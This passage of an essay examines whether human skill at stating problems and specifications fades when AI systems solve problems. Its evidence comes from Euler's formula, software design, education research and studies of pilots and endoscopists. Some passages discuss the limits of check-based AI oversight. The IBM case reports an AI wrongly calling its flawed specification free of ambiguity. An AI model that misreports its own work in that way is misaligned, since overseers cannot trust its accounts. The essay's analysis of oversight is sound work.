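A less obvious problem is that nobody checks the explanation of a proof that Lean has checked. A language model could give a pleasant, wrong account of why a correct theorem holds. Najib Idrissi (2026) uses models heavily, including to explain unfamiliar mathematics. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them to find what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically, but warns that the models' errors are not independent. A reader can partly test an explanation by using it to predict which altered versions of the theorem still hold, then having the machine try to prove or refute them. If the predictions keep failing, the reader has not understood why the theorem holds.

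Another question is whether enough people will study the solutions. Understanding can lag behind solutions and still be useful, because a specification writer only needs to have understood earlier ones, but the lag can't keep growing. If one paper in ten from the October release deserved Sahai's treatment, seventy groups would be busy for a term or a year with a single day's output. That doesn't seem fatal, since people may only need to digest enough solutions to keep the skill, but most solutions will go unread.

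Gowers's main fear is that people won't bother to learn mathematics at all, and that it will end up as Sadhukhan describes, with the papers intact but nobody able to use them. He compares this to a pandemic that killed every mathematician and nobody else. He thinks AI could have much the same effect within a decade or two, by removing the motive to spend years becoming an expert. He also thinks some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand mathematics, while others learn it in order to solve problems. Machines that solve everything take away the second group's reason for learning, however good the explanations are.

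Some people expect opaque solutions to be understood eventually, so they also expect people to keep working through them. The Riemann proof should be an easy test for this view, since so many mathematicians want to understand it. Gamburd mentions that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on Navier–Stokes with AI assistance, explained the main ideas of that work to Tao in half an hour on the telephone. If nobody can do that for the Riemann proof in five years, that will be strong evidence against this view. If people can do it for the Riemann proof but not for anything less famous, the view will be right only about famous results.

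### Skills that nobody misses

People used to be much better at arithmetic. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that machines have been better at sums for decades, and that it is hard to find anyone who regrets it much. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has kept changing, from geometric construction through symbolic calculation and numerical algorithms to computer-assisted proof. Nguyen expects AI to continue this pattern. It may take many mathematicians to interpret what a machine produces, which Nguyen doesn't necessarily see as a flaw.

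Gamburd disagrees with nearly all of this but supplies a good example in its favour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. Haken told a congress two years later that the computer could also print the proof, on perhaps 30,000 pages, but asked who wanted to see it. Nobody did, and no harm came from leaving it unread.

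These losses were harmless for three reasons. The specification of arithmetic is complete, so a calculator that was right yesterday is still right today. Mistakes tend to surface, because somebody adds the column on another machine or the bridge needs more steel than the supplier delivered. And the skill can be recovered, since anyone can relearn long division from a book in a few afternoons.

Most important, people who relied on calculators lost the skill of getting the answer but still knew which answer they wanted. A shopkeeper can manage without long division, but one who doesn't know whether to multiply or divide is in trouble, and a calculator makes it worse by giving the wrong answer instantly and to eight digits. Appel and Haken also still understood the strategy of their computer proof and knew what its two thousand checks were for.

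Losing the ability to write proofs by hand may well resemble losing long division, but specification expertise looks much more like knowing whether to divide. New problems need new specifications, weak specifications are hard to spot, and if Gowers is right about the pandemic, the skill would take decades to rebuild. The historical argument shows that losing a skill isn't automatically a disaster, and people who worry about deskilling should hear it more often. But it works here only if something else writes the specifications. Anyone who relies on it is claiming that losing the skill would do no harm, and an accident that the previous generation's experienced specification writers would have prevented would count against that claim.

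### Machines that pose the problems

Jacob Tsimerman ended his Fields Medal lecture in Philadelphia in July 2026 by predicting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and that it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. According to Plus Magazine, he said that "some version of maths as it exists today will be lost" and that it was fine to grieve. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he is "quite confident" that machines will very shortly be robustly better than professionals at what professionals now do. He is not enjoying the prospect. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so.

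Making a conjecture means choosing a problem, and stating it is mostly a matter of definitions. If Tsimerman is right, machines will do two of the three jobs that people did for the Riemann hypothesis, and perhaps also the third, vetting the statement. Gowers agrees that machines will eventually pose problems, build theories and formulate definitions. He thinks this might happen within two or three years, though people might get lucky and have quite a bit longer.

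Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, particularly for its effect on young mathematicians. It may be, but that has no bearing on whether the prediction will come true. His better argument is that AI has done well on questions people had already formulated, in fields whose concepts already existed. Machines learn by improving a score, and it is hard to think of a score that would have led anyone to invent calculus. Avigad, crediting Matthew Ballard, makes a similar point about Riemann's lecture. No training setup could have graded Riemann's decisions, because their benefits were diffuse and took decades to arrive.

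That makes training difficult, but people had the same difficulty. Avigad also says that Gauss chose the topic of the lecture, reportedly picking the one Riemann had prepared least, to see what he would make of it. Gauss couldn't have graded the lecture by its usefulness to Einstein either. Human taste developed without that score, and AI models train on the record of what human taste produced. Avigad was writing the day before OpenAI's October release and about six weeks before the Riemann proof. Sahai, writing in September, already credited the systems he used with beautiful new ideas. Over the past year, people who planned around what AI couldn't do in mathematics have been proved wrong, so it would be unwise to plan around this limitation.

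The harder question for safety is whether people should let machines write the specifications, even good ones. Sahai imagines an AI that proposes a one-terawatt fusion plant based on principles no human had conceived of, with robots ready to build it. Someone has to ask how to contain a failure, what happens to the stored energy when the plant shuts down, and which other questions to ask. The AI could prove guarantees about all of this, but, as with the power grid, they would be only as good as the model behind them. Sahai wants people who understand that model and the evidence for it.

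One reply is that AI should handle those questions too and then decide whether to build the plant. Sahai calls this a serious position but rejects it because decisions of enormous consequence would rest on reasons no human community understands. It would also undermine check-based safety, which was attractive because nobody had to trust the AI. If the AI also chooses what to check, people have to trust it to ask the right question, even if they can verify the answer. Having several AIs vet each other's specifications would help to the extent that they make different mistakes, but Idrissi's experience with proofs is a reason for caution.

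People who expect machines to take over writing specifications can accept that human skill will fade, because they think no one will need it. Their view would be less plausible if machine-drafted specifications kept failing in ways that informed people caught and other machines missed. People can test this on today's systems.

### Where the sides part

Most of this disagreement comes down to four questions, and the answers to some of them change how much the others matter.

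1. Does stating a good problem depend on having understood how people solved earlier ones? If it doesn't, opaque solutions may cost people a great deal of insight and leave specifications as good as ever.
2. Does the skill fade in people who already have it, once machines do the solving? They would be writing more specifications than before, which might keep them in practice, or might only keep them busy.
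3. Do newcomers still acquire it? Explanations on demand could make this easier than it has ever been, for those who still want to learn.
4. Will machines come to choose, state and validate problems better than people, and could people tell if they had? Anyone who answers yes to both can afford to be relaxed about the other three.

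## Whether stating a good problem depends on understanding earlier solutions

The best-known argument that solving a problem teaches people how to state it comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) tells the history of one formula as a classroom dialogue in which students keep proving, refuting and restating it. The formula is about *polyhedra*, solid shapes with flat faces. Leonhard Euler, who announced it around 1750, claimed that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

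Euler's own proof had a mistake, which is the subject of *The Flaw in Euler's Proof of His Polyhedral Formula* (Francese and Richeson, 2007). Lakatos's class starts from a later proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations* (Bağçe and Başkent, 2009) sets out Cauchy's proof in three steps, which are easiest to follow on a cube.

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. It becomes a small square inside a large one, with the corners joined. The corners and edges are all still there and one face has gone, so the total should now be 1, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
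2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces, so that every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which cancel out. The total is 8 − 17 + 10, still 1.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time, working from the outside. Removing a triangle costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and in both cases the total stays the same. After nine removals a single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

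Restoring the face removed at the start brings the total to 2. No step in the argument depends on the shape being a cube, so it looks like a proof for every polyhedron.

A solid cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Both are solids with flat faces, but the formula corners − edges + faces = 2 fails for both.

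Cauchy assumed, without saying so, that any polyhedron can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The hollow cube and the frame are exceptions. If you cut a face out of the hollow cube's outer surface, the inner box is still sealed and won't lie flat. If you cut a face out of the frame, what remains still loops round on itself and won't lie flat without tearing. Adding the assumption as a condition repairs the theorem, so that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. The philosopher Currie describes this pattern, in which somebody articulates a hidden lemma and then adds it to the theorem as a condition.

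The proof also tacitly assumes that a diagonal always cuts a face in two. If a small cube is glued to the middle of a large cube's top face, the count is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, though the shape has no cavity or tunnel. This happens because the large cube's top face is now a square ring. A line drawn from an outer corner of the ring to an inner corner does not cut it in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face. The theorem therefore also requires that no face has a hole.

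### Whether the counterexamples would have been enough

Lakatos's students first try to manage without the proof. When somebody produces an awkward shape, they change the definition of a polyhedron to exclude it. One student responds to the hollow cube by saying that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge give V − E + F = 3, so the next definition requires exactly two faces to meet at every edge. That definition still allows Kepler's urchin, a star-shaped solid that gives −6 when its faces are counted as twelve pentagrams. The picture frame meets every definition so far. Each change excludes the last awkward shape but doesn't help the students predict the next one.

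At one point the class reaches what Bağçe and Başkent call the Perfect Definition, under which a polyhedron is any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This satisfies the formula trivially, just as an empty list satisfied the specification for the sorting program, and a proof checker would accept it at once.

A more defensible response is to claim the formula only for convex shapes, those with no dents. That version is true, but it excludes too many shapes that also satisfy the formula. The urchin isn't convex, but *Euler's theorem under the microscope* points out that the formula holds for it if its surface is counted as 60 separate triangles, with 90 edges and 32 corners.

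Examples can also mislead when they satisfy the formula. Suppose a carpenter cuts the picture frame from a single board, so that the front and back are each one ring-shaped face. The count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The tunnel lowers the total by 2, but the two ring-shaped faces each raise it by 1, so anyone who tested the formula on this frame would wrongly conclude that tunnels don't affect the total. Cauchy's proof gives a reason to distrust this result, because the frame breaks two of the proof's assumptions.

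The historical evidence that counterexamples help people state a problem is stronger than the classroom evidence. Simon Lhuilier, a contemporary of Cauchy, sorted the exceptions to Euler's polyhedron formula into cavities, tunnels and ring-shaped faces. He got the idea of a cavity from a mineral collection where one crystal had grown around another. But Lhuilier was also working on a proof of the formula, so we can't tell how much he would have worked out from the crystals alone. Lakatos's dialogue doesn't settle the question either, because he rearranged the history to make a point about method.

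Someone repeating the exercise today would have an advantage over Lakatos's students. They could give each patched statement to an AI, which would return either a checked proof or a counterexample, so they would know when to stop patching and could reach a true theorem without reading a proof. The risk is that they would stop at "convex". The theorem would pass the check, and they would see no failure suggesting that it covers only a fraction of the shapes it could. Reading the proof would show them this, because it uses convexity only to stretch the surface flat.

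### Specifications that change along the way

A person can see what a solution produces, see it fail, or understand why it works. An opaque solution rules out only the understanding, since anyone can still run the program and look at the result. So it matters which of these teaches people to write better specifications. For Euler's formula, counterexamples were enough to show that the statement was wrong, but understanding the proof supplied the conditions under which it holds.

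Software engineers have argued about this since the early 1980s, when the standard advice was to finish the specification before starting on the program. William Swartout and Robert Balzer replied in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982) that this can't be done. Suppose a specification calls for a stack, a pile of items from which the program always takes the newest, and sets no limit on its size. A programmer who stores it in a fixed block of memory gives it a maximum depth, which somebody must either accept or remove. Similarly, a programmer writing a search command for a text editor might reuse an existing pattern-matching routine, notice that it handles wild cards, and add wild cards to the specification.

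The stack is not a serious problem for check-based safety, because a checker would reject the fixed block if the specification required an unlimited stack, and people would learn about the limit from the failure. But the programmer got the idea of asking for wild cards by looking inside a solution, and no failure would have prompted it. An AI could mention such possibilities unprompted, but then the person would be choosing from the AI's suggestions.

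The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He thought the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how their program deals with the world, and that they can't fully write it down. In one of his cases, a group built a compiler and another group took it over to extend the language. The newcomers had the code, thorough documentation and the original group's advice, but several of their designs ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have ruined its structure. The original group spotted this at once and proposed simple alternatives. Years later, after the newcomers had continued without the original group's help, the old structure was still visible but no longer useful.

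Naur's account of newcomers struggling to modify a compiler is the clearest testimony from software that understanding why a solution works matters. The newcomers could read everything, so if Naur is right, good explanations of machine-made programs would leave people in the same position. But the account is an anecdote from one of the field's founders, with no comparison group, and the newcomers' failure was in modifying a program. If an AI can rewrite the compiler from scratch whenever the specification changes, nobody needs to modify it well. People would still lose the ability to see that a new demand resembles something the system already handles, and that affects what they ask for.

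Designers also revise the problem as they work on a solution. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross, in *Creativity in the design process* (2001), analysed recordings of nine experienced industrial designers who thought aloud while designing a litter system for Dutch trains. A partial idea for a solution changed how the designers understood the problem, and the new problem suggested further ideas. Several had the idea of keeping newspapers apart from other litter, which changed the problem from one about bins to one about collecting paper. Each tended to think this idea was original, though other designers had it too.

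In that study, designers benefited from attempting a solution with their own half-formed ideas in view. The study didn't test whether they could have got the same benefit from looking at a finished design by someone else or by a machine. The sample was also small, with nine people doing one task. All nine were experienced, so the study shows how experts use attempts but gives little evidence of how they became experts.

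*Who Validates the Validators?*, by Shreya Shankar and colleagues (2024), studies a task much closer to writing specifications. Nine practitioners wrote criteria for judging a language model's outputs and then graded some of those outputs. Although they needed criteria to grade, they discovered what their criteria were through grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones as they went along. The paper calls this *criteria drift*. Some criteria depended so much on the particular outputs the practitioners had seen that they could hardly have been written in advance.

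People in that study could improve their specifications by seeing outputs, especially bad ones, without knowing how the model produced them. This is encouraging for check-based safety, as long as people look at plenty of outputs before they rely on a specification. One run of the sorting program is enough to show the problem, because anyone can see that the list is empty. But a proof that a power grid will never fail has no outputs to look at, and the failures that would expose a missing clause may be the ones people most want to avoid.

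### Children who make up their own problems

Researchers in mathematics education have studied the link between solving problems and posing them more directly than anyone else. In *An Analysis of Arithmetic Problem Posing by Middle School Students* (1996), Edward Silver and Jinfa Cai gave 509 American pupils a short story about three people sharing the driving on a trip. Jerome drove 50 miles, Elliot drove twice as far as Jerome, and Arturo drove 80 miles more than Elliot. The pupils had to write questions answerable from the story, such as the easy question of how far Elliot drove, or the harder one of whether Arturo drove more than half of the total distance (yes, 180 miles out of 330).

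The pupils also solved eight fairly hard problems. Strong solvers posed more mathematical questions than weak solvers did, and more complex ones. *Generalized and generative thinking in U.S. and Chinese students' mathematical problem solving and problem posing* (2002), by Cai and Stephen Hwang, later compared about 250 sixth-graders in China and the United States and found a stronger link between solving and posing among the Chinese pupils. The size of the link evidently depends on who is being taught and how, so a figure from one group of pupils may not apply to professional engineers.

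Good solvers could be good posers even if solving taught them nothing about posing. They may read more carefully, have had better teachers, or be better at arithmetic. Posing may also improve solving, which would explain part of the correlation between the two skills. *The Effects of Problem Posing on Student Mathematical Learning* (2014), by Roslinda Rosli and colleagues, pooled fourteen studies and concluded that practice in posing problems improves pupils' achievement and problem solving.

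None of these studies tests whether people can state good problems without understanding earlier solutions, because none compares people who have worked through solutions with people who never have. Their pupils had all solved problems throughout school. The problems they posed, such as a question about Elliot's mileage, also lacked the clauses that someone writing a specification might leave out.

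### Problems that teach something

Mathematicians who worry about running out of good problems are also making a claim about solving them. On 8 September, the day of the Navier–Stokes release, Tao (2026) compared good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can write down endless problems, such as finding some extremely distant digit of pi. Almost none are worth attention, because they connect to nothing else or are too easy or too hard to learn from. Tao fears that AI is using up fruitful problems faster than mathematicians can find more.

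Mathematicians find good problems by looking for places where known techniques narrowly fail, which requires a feel for what is difficult. According to Tao, AI has flattened the difficulty in many areas, so this feel no longer helps, and no clear new boundary has emerged between what machines can and can't do. Such a boundary must exist, since some problems are undecidable, but it is hard to locate because the technology changes quickly and AI companies don't publish their failures. Promising problems are now so scarce that a rumour about one can set off a rush to solve it with machines, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves.

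Two days later Tao described what people lose when they solve a problem by the quickest route. They get the answer, but they miss what the slower route would have taught them, the colleagues they would have worked with and the further questions they would have come across, which become the next problems to work on. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medallists that Tao posted, extends the point to other professions. Years of training used to produce both an answer and the ability to formulate new questions. When a machine supplies the answer directly, people get it without developing that ability.

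Some of this concerns mathematics as a human pursuit and doesn't carry over to safety. A specification for a port's schedule is worth writing even if nobody learns anything from it, because ships need to unload. There are also reasons to worry less about scarcity. In *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides from October, Tao (2026) says that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive computation, and that the frontier will always keep expanding. Companies could also restore part of the lost sense of difficulty by publishing what their systems failed to prove.

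Tao's account of how definitions develop matters more for specifications. His August essay divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians digest it, and making it part of the standard theory in textbooks. The last stage, which Tao calls *canonicalization*, is the slowest and the one AI can speed up least. It is also where definitions reach their best form. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao credits much of AI's success in mathematics to the canonical definitions that people spent centuries building.

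Specifications depend on definitions. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line because the library already defined the zeta function, in a form that mathematicians had tested for generations by using it in proofs. "Polyhedron" got its modern meaning in much the same way. If people stop working to understand solutions, new subjects may never acquire such definitions, and specifications in those subjects will have to define everything themselves over thousands of lines, as the statement of the Hodge conjecture did. AI systems could write those lines, perhaps elegantly, but people would have to read them without the long experience that made them trust the definition of zeta.

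Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people cannot work out what they need to know if they lack a crucial piece of understanding. When people outside mathematics bring a question to mathematicians, it is therefore usually not the one whose answer would help them most, which is why applied mathematics takes long collaboration. Cohn also argues that people cannot acquire this understanding passively from a book, tutor or video, but have to take the ideas apart and rebuild them.

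Cohn spent years on the problem of how densely spheres can pack in eight dimensions, which Maryna Viazovska then solved. Her proof opened many lines of work that he could join, and within about a week the two of them and three colleagues had used its method to settle the problem in 24 dimensions. A certificate that the eight-dimensional answer was correct could not have led to this. But the 24-dimensional question was also old. The proof showed people that it had become answerable, which is part of choosing problems, though a smaller part than inventing them.

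Mathematical questions also come from outside mathematics. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) reports from a decade of talking to biologists that many of their questions need mathematics that doesn't exist yet. Attempts to describe how gene frequencies drift through a population led probabilists to new kinds of random process. That question came from biology and didn't need an earlier proof to suggest it. But asking about genes is a different job from writing down a process that describes them, and Auffinger thinks mathematicians are needed for their skill at abstraction as well as for their proofs. This makes it hard to separate stating a problem cleanly from solving it.

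In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined the extreme case, an oracle that rules correctly on the truth of any mathematical statement, as Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) recount in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. Rav thought the oracle would end mathematics, because new concepts and methods come out of the search for proofs. Mathematicians now have something close to the oracle, and nobody yet knows if he was right. A report from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which Tao (2026) announced in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, lists finding promising questions among the tasks that will need people, but that prediction is as much a hope as a finding.

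### Conjectures that came without proofs

The obvious evidence against such a dependence is that people posed Fermat's Last Theorem long before anyone could prove it, and they posed the Riemann hypothesis even though it is still unproved. Two other conjectures show how much work it can take to pose a problem correctly.

In 1742 Christian Goldbach wrote to Euler that every whole number greater than 2 seemed to be a sum of three primes. Goldbach counted 1 as a prime. Mathematicians no longer do, partly because theorems about factorisation are simpler to state without it, and under their definition the claim fails for 3, 4 and 5. They use a version that Euler gave in reply, that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. Goldbach's idea was a good one without a proof and lasted for centuries, but its present wording depends a little on theorems about factorisation rather than sums.

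William Hodge's conjecture of 1950 needed much more. Roughly, it says which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes defined in the same way. In 1961 Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed that the conjecture was false as Hodge had stated it, with whole-number coefficients, and mathematicians switched to fractions. Alexander Grothendieck's 1969 paper *Hodge's general conjecture is false for trivial reasons* refuted a broader version that Hodge had also proposed. Atiyah and Hirzebruch relied on new theory that they had helped to develop, and it is hard to see how anyone would have found their counterexample by trying cases.

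We remember the conjectures that turned out to be sound, or that somebody corrected. A fair count would include the ones that were false, trivial or badly worded, but nobody has made such a count. Most of the famous conjectures that survived are about whole numbers, where Euler and Fermat could try a hundred cases in an afternoon, which someone who wants a specification for a power grid can't do.

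### Code that nobody read

The best recent evidence that people can specify a problem well without examining the solutions comes from IBM. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (Abu Nassar and Farchi, 2026) describes a simulation of how knowledge spreads through an organisation. Inventors form a network, and groups whose members are all linked to each other sometimes create a new piece of knowledge. A facilitator may add temporary links between inventors and earns a point whenever a group that uses one of those links creates something. An AI wrote all the code, and no one reviewed it by hand.

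On the first attempt, the developer gave the AI a rough description and corrected the program by watching what it did, which took about four hours. On the second, the developer asked the AI to look for ambiguities in the description before writing any code. It found several, including that the description could be read as erasing the network at every stage and that the formula for creating knowledge divided by zero at the start, when nobody had any knowledge. The AI recommended letting the added links accumulate, but the developer decided that they should vanish after each stage, which is what the simulation was supposed to be about. The program for this first part of the simulation then ran correctly on the first try, and the whole exercise took 20 minutes.

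This is about as strong as evidence for separability from a single case can be. People who never looked at the solution improved their specification until it worked. The AI also added a feature they hadn't asked for, averaging over many runs to make the comparisons statistically stable, which partly answers the worry about Swartout and Balzer's wild cards.

Several things made the task easy, though. The developer knew the subject and could tell from a plot whether the simulation was working. The second attempt also drew on lessons from four hours of watching an earlier version go wrong, which the 20 minutes don't count. And the program was small, according to the paper. Seeing the outputs, including the failures, mattered here and understanding the code didn't, but an experienced programmer who doesn't read one program can still draw on a career of working with others.

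A second experiment in the same paper went badly. The researchers had an AI condense the careful specification into three casual paragraphs, like a busy manager might write, and then had an AI turn those paragraphs back into mathematics. The AI described the result as free of ambiguity. In fact, the separate organisations were almost entirely missing, the facilitator could add unlimited links, and the simulation chose its group before the facilitator had added any links. The researchers, who knew what the old specification said, found these mistakes by reading the new one.

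Their automatic check might not have helped. It required that the knowledge created with the facilitator's help and the knowledge created without it add up to the total. If the simulation chooses the group too early, the facilitator never helps anybody, but the two amounts still equal the total.

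## Whether skills fade when machines do the work

The IBM researchers caught those mistakes because they still knew what the old specification said. After a few years of leaving such work to an AI, they might have missed them. Researchers have studied pilots, doctors and accountants who learned a job before a machine took over part of it. None of these people wrote specifications, so each result is relevant here only to the extent that the lost skill resembles judging a specification.

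### Skills that people stop using

In the early 1900s, a researcher named Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for a little over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, returned to the typewriter after 25 years without practice and again at the 50-year mark, when over 80 years old. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, concludes from several such experiments that people were worse at a skill when they returned to it than when they had stopped, but relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

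The best-known summary of later work is a 1998 *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of many others, by Arthur and colleagues. They combined 189 results from 53 articles on people tested before and after a period without practice. Tatel reports that people lost almost nothing within a day and about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more. A loss of that size puts the average trainee below about 92% of the group's scores at the end of training. The loss was larger for cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than for physical ones (0.75).

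Judging a specification is a cognitive task, but the 1998 analysis's finding about cognitive tasks may not apply to it. The tasks in that analysis included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with noticing that a sorted list has lost a number. The long-term figure is also uncertain, because half the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2%, about four results, came from gaps of more than a year. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found that people lost more when a task made greater cognitive demands, but found only modest losses on complex tasks. Writing a specification for a power grid is both cognitive and complex, so we can't predict from these findings how much of that skill people would lose.

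Tatel's analysis is much larger, with results from 457 sources, and includes far more studies with gaps of months or years. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, or nearly one standard deviation in a year. In the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people who didn't use a skill lost half of what training had given them in about six and a half months when measured by accuracy, and in about 13 months when measured by speed. Both versions cover only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, so they leave out reading and reasoning.

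All of this research also concerns people who had mostly stopped practicing. Specification writers would keep writing specifications but no longer solve the problems themselves, so studies of people who kept their jobs after a machine took over part of the work are more useful.

### Pilots who still fly

Airline pilots are an obvious group to study for skill loss, because they fly hundreds of hours a year while a computer does most of the steering and navigating. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator and took the automation away in stages. A copilot working with the researchers carried out orders but gave no advice. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. The crew enters the whole route into this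 computer before departure, and it then tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically.

The pilots could still fly by hand, and mostly held their course, height and speed, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot which way to steer turned off.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, using older radio beacons. They remembered how to work the equipment, and all but one tuned it correctly. But four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and those four later passed at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where a pilot must abandon the landing if the runway isn't in sight. Three pilots went below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a mistake of this kind. According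 to Casner and colleagues, the serious errors happened when pilots failed to look back at the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

The team also switched off the cockpit's fault warnings without telling the pilots and then broke three instruments. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but working out what to do about it was harder. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height. Only nine worked out what was wrong with the heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings failed together, 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, one of them 13 times.

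This is closer to judging specifications than it may look, because keeping track of the whole flight and diagnosing a puzzling instrument both take judgement. But the part of the skill that held up best, noticing that something is wrong, depended on an instrument showing an odd reading, and a missing clause in a specification produces no such visible sign.

The study can't show that these pilots were ever better, because the team tested each of them on a single day and had no earlier scores for comparison. The team had only the pilots' recollection that they had once had plenty of training. The study also included only 16 pilots, all volunteers.

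*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots chosen at random instead of relying on volunteers. Each flew a landing approach by hand, without the steering display. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and leave most of the flying to the autopilot, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school.

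*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each but had landed only three or four times in the past month. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and had landed 16 or 17 times. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits required for their licence. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain all of the difference.

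These results seem to conflict with those from NASA, where pilots kept their ability to steer by hand. Much of the conflict probably comes from how the teams measured skill. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while the German teams recorded every small drift from the ideal path, so the same pilot could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Either way, a long career protected skills less than one might hope. The mathematicians who vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could not count on their past work to preserve their skills for decades. The same finding is encouraging for people who keep practising, provided that writing specifications is the right practice for judging them.

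Pilots were also poor judges of how much they had lost. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and colleagues add that those pilots had rated their own skills higher than their simulator results warranted. This gives some support to the claim that people don't notice the loss, at least until somebody tests them.

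### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence about AI itself comes from four clinics in Poland, where doctors use a flexible camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. For a randomised trial, the system was automatically switched on for some days and off for others.

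In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI was introduced. In the three months before, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done on days when the AI was off. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

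The later group of patients was slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and included more men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower once the doctors had been working with AI. Doctors found about as many of the more dangerous, advanced adenomas per examination as before, and found cancer in six patients before and eight after, though these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

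The main weakness is that no clinic went without AI over the same months. Other changes at these clinics that winter could have contributed to the fall, so the study can't show how much of it, if any, was due to the AI. When critics wrote to the journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

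In one of those letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but interpret it as *skill reallocation*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere, for instance into seeing every fold of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. In their view, this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. That is reasonable, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else, so reallocation is as much a hypothesis as deskilling.

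In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to eye-tracking research in which doctors using AI looked at less of the bowel wall. They think doctors start waiting for the machine's markings instead of searching. This would explain why the change was so fast, since a doctor with 28 years of experience doesn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months but might well stop looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar, and Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes their view that doctors who are constantly exposed to AI can become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. If so, the doctors lost vigilance, which should be easier to recover than knowledge. The loss would do as much harm while it lasted, since a specification reviewer who has stopped looking hard will miss a clause just as one who lacks the knowledge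 would.

However, the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a "reassuring signal" that doctors learn from working with the AI. For now, it would be rash either to treat the Polish result as established or to dismiss it.

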